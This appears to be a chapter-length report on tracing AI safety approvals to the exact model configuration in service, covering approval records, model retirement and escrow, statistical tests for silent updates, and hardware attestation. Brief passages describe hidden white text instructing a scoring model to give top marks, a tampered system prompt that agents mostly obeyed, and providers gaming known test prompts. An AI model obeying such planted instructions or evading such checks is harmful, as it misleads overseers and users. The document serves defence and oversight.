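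A hash doesn't show who approved the list, so the approver adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone alters the list, the check fails. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that developers can hash and sign weights and datasets and record a system's components in an "AI bill of materials". In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published the first full version of a common format for signing models. The format puts the hashes of all a model's files in one list, which the developer signs.

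A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed those files, but not that this person read the test results. If the engineers who prepare a release also hold the safety committee's key, they can sign without the committee, so the signature is weak evidence that the committee approved the release.

The log of changes connects the approved version to later ones. Git makes its own log hard to falsify because the hash of each commit also covers the hash of the commit before it. A developer could treat approvals the same way. If *L*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the log so far and *e*ₙ is the newest entry, the new hash is

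*L*ₙ = *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ).

Each entry in the log includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry changes every later hash. The developer could still rewrite the whole log, so someone outside the release team should keep a copy of the latest hash. A board secretary could copy it into the minutes.

The release check is a program that hashes what engineers are about to release and blocks it unless the hash is on the approved list. Without this check, the record only shows what should be running. But a very strict check would sometimes do harm by delaying urgent fixes. For example, users were better off because OpenAI did not wait for a committee before its Sunday-night fix to GPT-4o. A developer could let a named engineer approve an emergency change, provided that the change is logged and the committee reviews it within days.

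Developers may well run such checks, but they publish little about them. OpenAI told Stanford CRFM that it had tested o3 and o4-mini at intermediate checkpoints and then run "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates". Its description doesn't mention comparing the files tested in that sweep with the files it deployed.

Software engineers have another safeguard that is much harder to apply to AI. In a reproducible build, several people independently turn the same source code into a program and get exactly the same file, which is good evidence that nobody added anything during the build. Training a large model costs too much to repeat for this check, and small differences in the order of calculations would probably produce different weights anyway. Reviewers therefore have to rely on the developer's account of how it produced the weights from the training data. They could repeat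 some of the later steps, such as quantization. If the developer's quantization method always gives the same output, a reviewer with the approved original can quantize it too and check whether the hashes match.

### A specimen approval record

The record below uses invented values for an imaginary model, Heron 2, and shortens each hash to eight characters.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | heron-2-0112 |
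| Weights | 9f3c41d8 |
| System prompt | 27be605a |
| Safety classifiers | c815f02e |
| Tools, routing and settings | 60d7a94b |
| Serving software | 1ea25c73 |
| Whole configuration | b4480e96 |
| Hacking test, 15 January | Below the danger threshold; helpful-only variant 5d02e7b1, no classifiers |
| Expert red teaming, 16 January | No serious fault; checkpoint 83aa19f4 of 2 January, with the approved prompt and classifiers |
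| Refusal test, 20 January | Refused 97% of dangerous requests; configuration b4480e96 |
| Changes since the tested versions | Ten more days of training after checkpoint 83aa19f4; none since the refusal test |
| Approved by | Safety committee, 24 January |
| Expires | 24 July |

Only the refusal test used the configuration that the committee approved. The hacking test used a helpful-only variant, which is normal. The experts used a checkpoint with ten days less training, so the committee may want the developer to explain why their findings still apply.

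On 3 March an engineer adds one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to be less cautious with people who say they are doctors, and nothing else changes.

| Entry | Approved | In service on 3 March | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | heron-2-0112 | heron-2-0112 | Yes |
| Weights | 9f3c41d8 | 9f3c41d8 | Yes |
| System prompt | 27be605a | e19c3d07 | **No** |
| Safety classifiers | c815f02e | c815f02e | Yes |
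| Tools, routing and settings | 60d7a94b | 60d7a94b | Yes |
| Serving software | 1ea25c73 | 1ea25c73 | Yes |
| Whole configuration | b4480e96 | 70f2ab15 | **No** |

The refusal test covered configuration b4480e96, which is no longer in service. Its result could easily be different now, since anyone can claim to be a doctor. The red-teamed configuration now differs from the live system in its prompt as well as its training. The hacking test is about as relevant as before, because it measured what the model could do without its safeguards.

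Someone would notice the change only by comparing the recorded configuration with the one in service. The name and weights are the same, the expiry date is months away, and the committee's signature is still valid because nobody has altered the record it covers.

A release check would have stopped the new prompt until someone approved it. That person would have to read the added sentence, because even correcting a comma changes the hash completely, so the hash can't show how much the prompt changed. The log should therefore describe each change in plain language next to the new hash.

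A real service would need many such entries, because developers run different configurations for different products, countries and experiments. Each OpenAI model name has many fingerprint codes behind it, so approving every combination of hardware and software separately would probably be unmanageable. A developer could instead approve a range of combinations after testing that they give similar answers.

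The record should also preserve the test itself. In September 2025 Facchini asked several models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, one of them, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as strong. With only one repetition, Facchini could not measure how much such results normally vary. The 2025 responses also lacked a record of which model had answered, so Facchini could not determine why the preference had changed. The original prompts survived only because Facchini had kept the files. Without them, a difference in the prompts would have been another possible explanation.

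### What a director could ask for

Checking a hash takes no technical training, since a director only has to see whether two strings of characters are the same. She could ask management for:

1. a list of every configuration that customers, partners or staff can now reach, with the signed approval record for each;
2. a fresh hash of one live configuration, computed during the meeting by someone outside the product team;
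3. a short explanation for each test that used a different version from the approved one;
4. all entries in the change log since the last meeting, including emergency changes.

If a configuration has no record, either nobody approved it or nobody can show that it was approved. In the Heron example, a director would see 70f2ab15 on the screen and b4480e96 in the record, and could ask what had changed even if she didn't know what a system prompt is.

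She would still have to trust the person computing the hash, who could hash a stored copy of the approved files while the servers ran something else. Ruling that out requires the hardware and cryptographic methods discussed later. Ku and Siddiqui don't count a check as independent if the checker is under the same management as the people who made the record, and they want the checker's own signature as evidence that the check took place. A company's internal auditors would not count as independent under this rule, though they would be a better choice than the product team.

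Customers and researchers can't attend the board meeting, so they would need some of this information to be public. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) suggested a trusted registry of models, audits and findings, which could help users confirm that a deployed model is the one that was audited. In 2026, developers were publishing many safety results but very little that would let anyone check whether the audited and deployed models match.

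### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In their Silent Updates Scorecard of August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall used 29 questions to assess how nine developers disclose versions and changes. One person scored all nine from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author later checked whether the evidence justified each score, and on questions where every developer had scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples. No second person scored the developers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree.

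OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. Two questions did not apply to Cohere, which got 22 out of 35, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI. The totals are a poor measure of whether a reader can trace a safety result to a version, because many of the points are for other things, such as notice periods.

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it tested, and only for some of its figures. None gives outsiders a way to match an answer from its API to the safety evaluation of the system that produced it.

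That last zero depends on a strict reading of the question. A customer can at least call a snapshot with the same name as the one Anthropic says it tested. Abraham and Bucknall don't count this as a match because customers have only the provider's word that the named weights, prompt and classifiers produced the answer. They are right that a name isn't proof, but a developer that names the tested snapshot has done more than one that doesn't, and both score zero on this question.

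More commonly, a safety report doesn't identify the exact version tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which snapshot produced them. Programmers can call a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but an auditor who got worse results from it could not tell whether the model had changed since the tests or was never the one tested. OpenAI could have removed much of this uncertainty by naming the snapshot in the card.

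Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available through its API. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the service is running an identical copy. That claim is too strong if the evaluator never receives the files, because Replicate could in principle show one hash and run a different model. But the system does prevent an honest company from accidentally moving a name to a new version, and it shows that permanent, content-based identifiers are practical in a commercial service. A developer with its own classifiers and routing would have more components to hash than Replicate does.

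Another host, Together AI, is the only one of the seven in the study that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs its models, so its customers can find out whether they are using a quantized copy.

A public log can also be incomplete. OpenAI described its release notes as a page that "chronicles every model update", and Stanford CRFM gave the company credit for them, but they omit the deployment of the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot.

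All of these scores measure only public information. A developer that kept a perfect internal record of every release but published none of it would score zero, even though its directors might be very well informed. The scorecard is strong evidence that outsiders can't trace safety results to the models in service, but not that the companies can't.

### Keeping the tested version

Suppose researchers discover a new way to make models explain how to grow a pathogen, and a developer wants to know whether the version it approved last January was vulnerable. The approval record contains that version's hash and its old test results, but none of those tests covered the new attack, so someone has to run the model again.

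The model the board reviewed may no longer be available. Ku and Siddiqui describe a count of 22 retired models from three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. Seventeen lasted less than two years. The sample is incomplete, but Facchini had a similar experience. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, providers had retired two within about a year, and a third was no longer on the service Facchini had used to test it. *AI model history is being lost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about research and accountability in general.

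Customers can't rely on much warning before a model is shut down. None of the six companies that Facchini studied promises a year's notice, and none guarantees in its contracts to keep a particular model unchanged. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in three months, although it had promised six months' notice for such models in its documentation. In its earlier answers to Stanford CRFM, OpenAI had promised only "at least three months' notice", which this announcement would have satisfied. A customer planning to re-examine the model later would have needed to know which promise was current.

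The date also depends on which service sells the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An approval record should therefore name the service as well as the model.

An investigator cannot assume that a retired model's replacement will behave like the original. Groq, another host, recommends OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' existing answers to 50 cases that each had to approve or decline, and found that the decisions differed in 19 (38%). The models had run with different settings, which may explain part of the gap.

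The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model in working order.

A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retirement has disadvantages, and according to Facchini, the company has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, since a trillion of them at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping the model usable is harder, because an investigator also needs the old prompts, classifiers and serving software, as well as suitable chips.

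Even an exact copy of a model may not repeat an earlier answer. In the data that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed, each model judged each case three times at a temperature of zero, and the three decisions conflicted about 2% of the time. An investigator would have to repeat the important questions many times and compare how often each answer appeared.

The developer also decides who may examine a preserved model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes a scenario in which a provider stores and signs its weights after an incident, while the regulator can keep only transcripts and the version names that the provider reported. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model, and it cannot independently tell which version caused the harm.

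Escrow would take some of this control away from the developer. An independent custodian would hold a copy of the approved version and release it for examination under conditions both sides had accepted in advance. Siddiqui argued for "evidentiary model escrow" in an earlier paper, *The Retiring Witness*. In their joint proposal, Ku and Siddiqui treat escrow as one of several ways to keep a model available, and ask that any record mentioning it also describe the arrangement and its limits.

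Escrow would be most useful after a serious accident, when the developer has the least reason to help. In the Grok case, the European Commission could have used it to compare the faulty version with the corrected one. The custodian would hash the files on arrival and compare the hashes with the approval record, so the developer could not deposit a safer version instead.

The main objection is the risk of theft. A store of the world's most capable models, including helpful-only variants that would help almost anyone with almost anything, would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services. The custodian would also need supervision. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, and they describe technical methods for dividing control among several parties. For example, the custodian could hold only an encrypted copy, with the key split between the developer, the custodian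 and a regulator so that any two could decrypt it. A thief would then need the file and two parts of the key. But somebody would have to decrypt the model to run it, probably on powerful computers that the developer owns.

These risks make escrow hard to justify for every snapshot. It makes more sense for versions that came close to a danger threshold or were involved in a serious incident, because disputes about them are more likely and more important. For other models, the developer could keep the approved version and give an outsider only the configuration hash, which would cost almost nothing and create no new target for thieves. If the developer later produced a different version, an examiner could use the hash to detect the substitution, but not to recover a deleted version.

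## Recognising a model version from its answers

Outsiders who can't hash a provider's files can still compare its answers with those from another service. If two services run the same model with the same settings, both should give any particular answer to a prompt at the same rate. If they don't, something in their configurations differs. This test needs only ordinary access to both services.

A single pair of answers is not enough to identify a version, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name or maker, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which gave its name as GPT-4. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could at best name their family and developer, and answered questions about their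 size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time.

### A two-sample test, step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a standard way of judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. One set contains answers from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The other comes from the live service. The test has four steps:

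1. Choose the prompts and settings. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Collect answers from both sides. They took about ten per prompt, or 250 from each side.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets.
4. Find out how large a distance chance would produce. One way is to mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and compute the distance again, a thousand times or so. The *p*-value is the share of these random divisions with a distance at least as large as the real one.

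Their distance is an estimate of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which both have the same token. For answers to different prompts, *k* is zero. If *k̄* is the average over all pairs of different answers, R stands for the reference and L for the live service, then

*D* = *k̄*(R, R) + *k̄*(L, L) − 2*k̄*(R, L).

If both sides run the same model, answers from different sides resemble each other as much as answers from the same side, and *D* is close to zero.

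Suppose a tester asks each side three times to describe the sea in three words:

| Reference | Live service |
|---|---|
| blue and calm | grey and cold |
| blue and cold | grey and rough |
| blue and calm | blue and cold |

Two reference answers share 2.33 words on average, two live answers share 1.67, and a reference answer and a live one share 1.56. The distance is 2.33 + 1.67 − 2 × 1.56, or about 0.89. Three of the ten ways to divide these six answers into two groups of three give a distance at least that large. The *p*-value is therefore 0.3, so the apparent shift from blue to grey could easily be chance. With three answers on each side the *p*-value can't fall below 0.1, so a real test needs many more answers.

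The distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "blue sea" or "grey sky" and another writes "blue sky" or "grey sea", each half the time, the distance between them is zero however many answers the tester collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also tried methods that can in principle detect any difference, but with small samples these performed worse on most of the changes they studied.

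### How often the test detects a change

With 250 answers from each side, the test detected quantized and watermarked copies (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording) with a median power of 77.4%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. The median conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected | False alarms |
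|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

False alarms were measured by comparing each model with itself. For Gemma-2 9B, the test flagged the 8-bit copy no more often than it flagged the unaltered model, so a customer could not learn from a pass whether the provider had quantized the model to 8 bits. Cai and colleagues also found that the test rarely detected quantization in smaller models, with power below 20% and usually close to 5%.

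Further training was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after one pass through them the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore notice that a provider has retrained a model without guessing what the new training data was about.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) run by nine companies. The endpoints all offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful and failed an endpoint only if the *p*-value was below 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

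Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Answers from its version of Llama-3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another company's model, because the test can detect a difference without identifying its cause. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, which a difference in settings could also explain.

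Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication. The researchers released their code and a million answers, so others can check the results.

### Telling models apart and detecting a small change

LLMmap, a method by Pasquini and colleagues, identifies which of a list of known models produced a set of answers. It uses eight prompts chosen from about 50 candidates, which included questions about who created the model, requests it should refuse, ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of the known models.

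Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications with many different system prompts and settings, then tested it on applications that were not in the training data. It identified the correct version out of 42 in 95.3% of cases, and in about 90% with only three questions. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because the network confused it with Smaug, a fine-tuned copy. When the researchers left a model out of training and only added its fingerprint to the list afterwards, accuracy averaged 81.2%.

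These figures do not mean that LLMmap would notice 95% of silent updates. Its designers trained it to recognise a model despite changes to the system prompt and settings, so it should give the same name before and after a provider rewrites the prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that methods for telling models apart generally average out the variation within each model, which may be exactly what an evaluator wants to detect.

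Identification becomes less accurate as the models become more alike. Earlier researchers reported that text classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling apart the answers of unrelated models, and around 80% accurate for larger and smaller models from one series. Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copies, with 10,000 training examples of each version. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) gave LLMmap the harder task of matching 22 derived models to their originals. LLMmap's first guess was right for five, and the right answer was among its first three guesses for 11.

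An auditor can use both kinds of test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied LLMmap and Gao and colleagues' equality test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Both methods found discrepancies in what one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. Such an audit compares a service with the official one, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a change that OpenAI itself has made. The paper also warns that a service can pass the equality test without being faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

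### More information from each answer

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the live service, but the tester must also run a trusted copy of the model. The tester uses this copy to generate many answers to each prompt. Every answer, including the live service's, is then scored by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens each chosen token was. A high score means that the answer contains words the trusted copy would seldom choose.

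The tester then ranks the live answer among the reference answers. If its score is higher than 93 out of 100 of them, its rank is 0.93. When both sides run the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For *n* prompts, with the ranks in ascending order *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

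Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.51, because the live service keeps producing words that have low probability under the trusted copy.

With the same number of paid requests, Zhu and colleagues' test had more statistical power than Gao and colleagues' in every scenario they tried. These included quantization, extra training, a hidden system prompt that weakened refusals, and replacement with a different model. Zhu and colleagues were evaluating their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. A bigger limitation is that the test requires a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can download Llama, but they can't run a private copy of GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might be able to run one.

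Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. They can reveal changes that would take thousands of ordinary answers to detect. Suppose an update raises the probability of a particular first word from 50% to 52%. A tester who sees only the chosen words would need about 9,800 answers from each version to detect this reliably, while one who sees the probabilities could notice it after a few requests if those probabilities are normally steady. Cai and colleagues concluded that log-probabilities give stronger guarantees than text alone. In March 2025, however, Anthropic returned none, while OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position.

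More efficient checks would make continuous monitoring more practical. Abraham and Bucknall cite two papers by Chauvin and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, for efficient ways to detect silent updates. Both aim to detect changes in one service over time, which LLMmap was not designed to do.

### How many answers a safety comparison needs

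A board usually cares less about whether the wording has changed than about whether the model fails more often. Suppose the approved version answered 2% of the dangerous requests that it should have refused, and the board wants to know if an update has raised this to 4%. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

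The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is adequate when each version produces more than a few failures. By this formula, the tester needs about 1,140 answers from each version and would expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Answers needed from each version |
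|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 118,000 |

Each row compares a failure rate with one twice as high, but each tenfold drop in the rates raises the number of answers needed by a factor of ten or more. Rare failures still matter in a popular product. If users made a million dangerous requests, the two rates in the last row would produce 200 and 400 harmful answers.

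The answers also have to be independent. A thousand answers to one question about nerve agents would measure how the model handles that question, not dangerous requests in general. A tester therefore needs many different questions, and writing them is much harder than sending them.

Gao and colleagues need only 250 answers because their test uses every token, whereas a refusal test reduces each answer to a pass or a fail. But their test may detect changes in wording that have no effect on safety. They found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on a coding test (*R*² = 0.39). An evaluator could run this small test often and repeat the larger safety test when the small one finds a change.

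This plan fails if the routine test uses only prompts whose answers don't depend on the safeguards. For example, if a provider loosens a classifier that screens chemistry questions, the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages won't change. So the routine prompts should include some dangerous requests, especially borderline ones, where a small change in the safeguards is most likely to change the answer.

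### False alarms, missing references and known prompts

Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different answers on different hardware or serving software, and a sensitive test will detect these differences if it has enough answers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that OpenAI's system_fingerprint codes vary enough to defeat tests that treat any change in the answers as a change of model. This may be too pessimistic, because they analysed only the codes, but a tester should first measure how much the answers vary, for example by comparing the live service with itself at different hours and from different accounts. The tester can then investigate only differences larger than those.

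Mistakes by the tester can also cause false alarms. Llama-3.1's standard software inserts the current date into each prompt. Gao and colleagues noticed from the length of the prompts that the commercial services were not doing this, and changed their own set-up to match. Otherwise, the services and their own set-up would have been given different prompts.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week on a service that never changes, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect. A tester can instead collect fresh answers after a first alarm and report a change only if a second test confirms it.

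The tester also needs a reference sample from the right version. For a closed model, someone has to collect it while that version is available, and customers can't collect one from a checkpoint that the developer never sells. An evaluator with access before release could save a few hundred answers, with the exact prompts and settings, and later compare them with the public model's answers. If the earliest reference dates from the week after launch, a match shows only that the service has stayed much the same since then, not that the launched model was the one the board reviewed.

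Partial replacements are harder to detect, whether the provider is running an honest trial on some users or secretly mixing in answers from a cheaper model. If a fraction *q* of the answers comes from a different model, the true value of Gao and colleagues' distance is *q*² times its value after a complete replacement. If one answer in five comes from the other model, the distance is 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models, also tries to estimate this fraction for services that forward customers' requests to other companies' models.

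A provider that knows the test prompts can defeat the test by making sure those prompts still get the expected answers. Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by using prompts that look like ordinary customers' questions. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the test, while keeping a second set private and changing it regularly. If the test detects a change with the private prompts but not the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the test. These precautions make cheating harder, but passing the test still doesn't prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to cheat. Proof would require evidence from inside the provider's systems, such as attestation.

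### Terms of service that restrict testing

Testers may also need permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine developers in their study restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, banning use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader restrictions on using their services to compete with them.

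The figure of six is therefore less alarming than it sounds. A university researcher who checks whether a model has changed is not building a rival product, and a court might well agree. But the researcher would bear the risk that it didn't, and a provider can close an account long before a court considers the question. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. This shows that providers do enforce these clauses, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

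Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had already proposed a safe harbour for AI evaluation and red teaming.

Any notice that such a rule requires testers to give the provider should come after they collect answers, so that the provider can't prepare for the test. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude auditing firms, which charge for their work and may be better equipped than a university to test a service every week. The rule would also have to stop providers from closing testers' accounts, because testers who are protected from lawsuits still need access to the model. In return, regulators could limit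 the number of requests and require testers to keep any dangerous answers confidential.

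## Proving which version is running with hardware and cryptography

A provider that knows the test prompts can defeat outside tests, so firmer evidence of a model's identity has to come from the machines that run it. Outsiders need the provider's cooperation to get this evidence, whether the provider runs the model on processors that report what they have loaded or attaches a mathematical proof to an answer.

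### How a server shows what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that keeps its code and data out of reach of the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software and data it is running. In remote attestation, somebody elsewhere asks for this statement and checks it:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the code, weights, system prompt and settings and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
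2. The verifier sends a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved values.

If *M* is the measurement, *N* the random number and *t* the time, the attestation is

*A* = Sign(*M* ‖ *N* ‖ *t*).

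In the specimen record for the imaginary Heron 2, the approved configuration had the hash b4480e96, and an engineer's extra sentence in the system prompt changed it to 70f2ab15. If Heron 2 ran in a TEE, a verifier who asked before and after the edit would get these results:

| Check | Approved prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random number sent | 5c1e77d0 | a93b20f6 |
| Random number returned | 5c1e77d0 | a93b20f6 |
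| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Measurement | b4480e96 | 70f2ab15 |
| On the approved list | Yes | **No** |

The report on the edited prompt is genuine, and the verifier rejects it only because its measurement isn't on the list. A provider trying to hide the edit could not change the measurement to b4480e96 without invalidating the signature. It could not send an old report either, because that would contain an old random number. Unlike the hash computed at a board meeting, the report doesn't require trust in the person who produces it.

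A large model's weights may not fit in the image from which the TEE starts. In that case, the TEE can load the weights later, hash them and include the hash in the signed report. The verifier has to trust the program that did the hashing, but the measurement covers that program.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated organisations whose AI agents exchange requests, then replaced an agent's system prompt with a malicious one. The models refused to comply in only 27% of trials. Comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one stopped every attempt. Attempts to swap in another model had always succeeded until the researchers added a separate comparison of the running model with the approved one, which stopped them all.

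The perfect scores are unsurprising, since a changed prompt or model doesn't match the approved one. The low scores are more informative, because they show that a model can't be relied on to resist tampered instructions, and that a substitute model won't necessarily perform badly enough to be noticed. But the simulation had no attestation hardware. Each agent's host reported what it was running, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could send a false report. A TEE's signature is meant to prevent such false reports.

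### A protocol for grant applications

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out a complete protocol for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write for the machine. A rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it had adopted. The design handles each proposal as follows:

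1. The agency hashes the original file, removes hidden material such as white text that tells the model to give top marks, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The TEE loads the model, scoring rules and prompt template, and an outside verifier checks its attestation against the approved values.
3. Software in the TEE confirms the hash of the cleaned proposal, scores it and hashes the result.
4. The TEE signs a bundle containing the hashes, the attestation, a timestamp and the scores. Its signing key exists only for that session, and the attestation covers the key.
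5. The agency adds the bundle to a log, and a human panel decides whether to fund the project.

On appeal, an auditor can use the bundle to confirm that the approved model scored the proposal and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. The cleaning is less well protected because it happens outside the TEE. If the agency's software deleted a paragraph by mistake, the TEE would still score the shortened proposal. To catch this, the auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the hashes.

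Bicakci wants the agency to sign the list of approved values when it adopts the policy and to publish it in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but not undetected changes. If the agency kept the list private, it could respond to an appeal by adding whatever configuration it had used, and every check would succeed. It could also show different lists to different people. The list contains only hashes of the scoring rules, so publishing it doesn't reveal them. Bicakci suggests a similar log for the bundles, built as a Merkle tree, in which one top hash covers every entry. Anyone who saved yesterday's top hash can verify that today's log still contains yesterday's entries.

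An AI developer could likewise publish the configuration hash from each approval record in a public log. Customers and regulators would see each approval and its date, although the log couldn't stop the developer from approving a bad configuration. Bicakci also points out that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list, and would prefer an independent custodian such as a regulator.

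### Safety tests inside a TEE

The grant protocol covers a model in use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) apply attestation to the safety test as well, so that users can check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The auditor sends encrypted test questions and software to a TEE, and the developer sends encrypted weights. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, software and questions to the score. A TEE that serves users then loads a model only if its hash matches the model hash in that statement, and it signs each answer together with the model's hash, the prompt and the score.

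The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time required running the model on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, quantized to 4 bits.

| | TEE | Same cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

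At these prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU with ordinary processors without a TEE. The TEE roughly doubled the cost, and the slow processors account for the rest. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a TEE on a suitable GPU might cost as little as five times the normal price, but they did not test one.

Even at the measured cost, a one-time test is affordable. The refusal test described earlier, with 1,140 answers, would cost about $13 and take 34 hours if each answer had 200 tokens. This method would not be feasible for serving millions of customers or for testing a model too large for the hardware. In 2025 the TEEs on Nvidia's H100 chips could not span several GPUs, according to Schnabl and colleagues, and the largest models need many.

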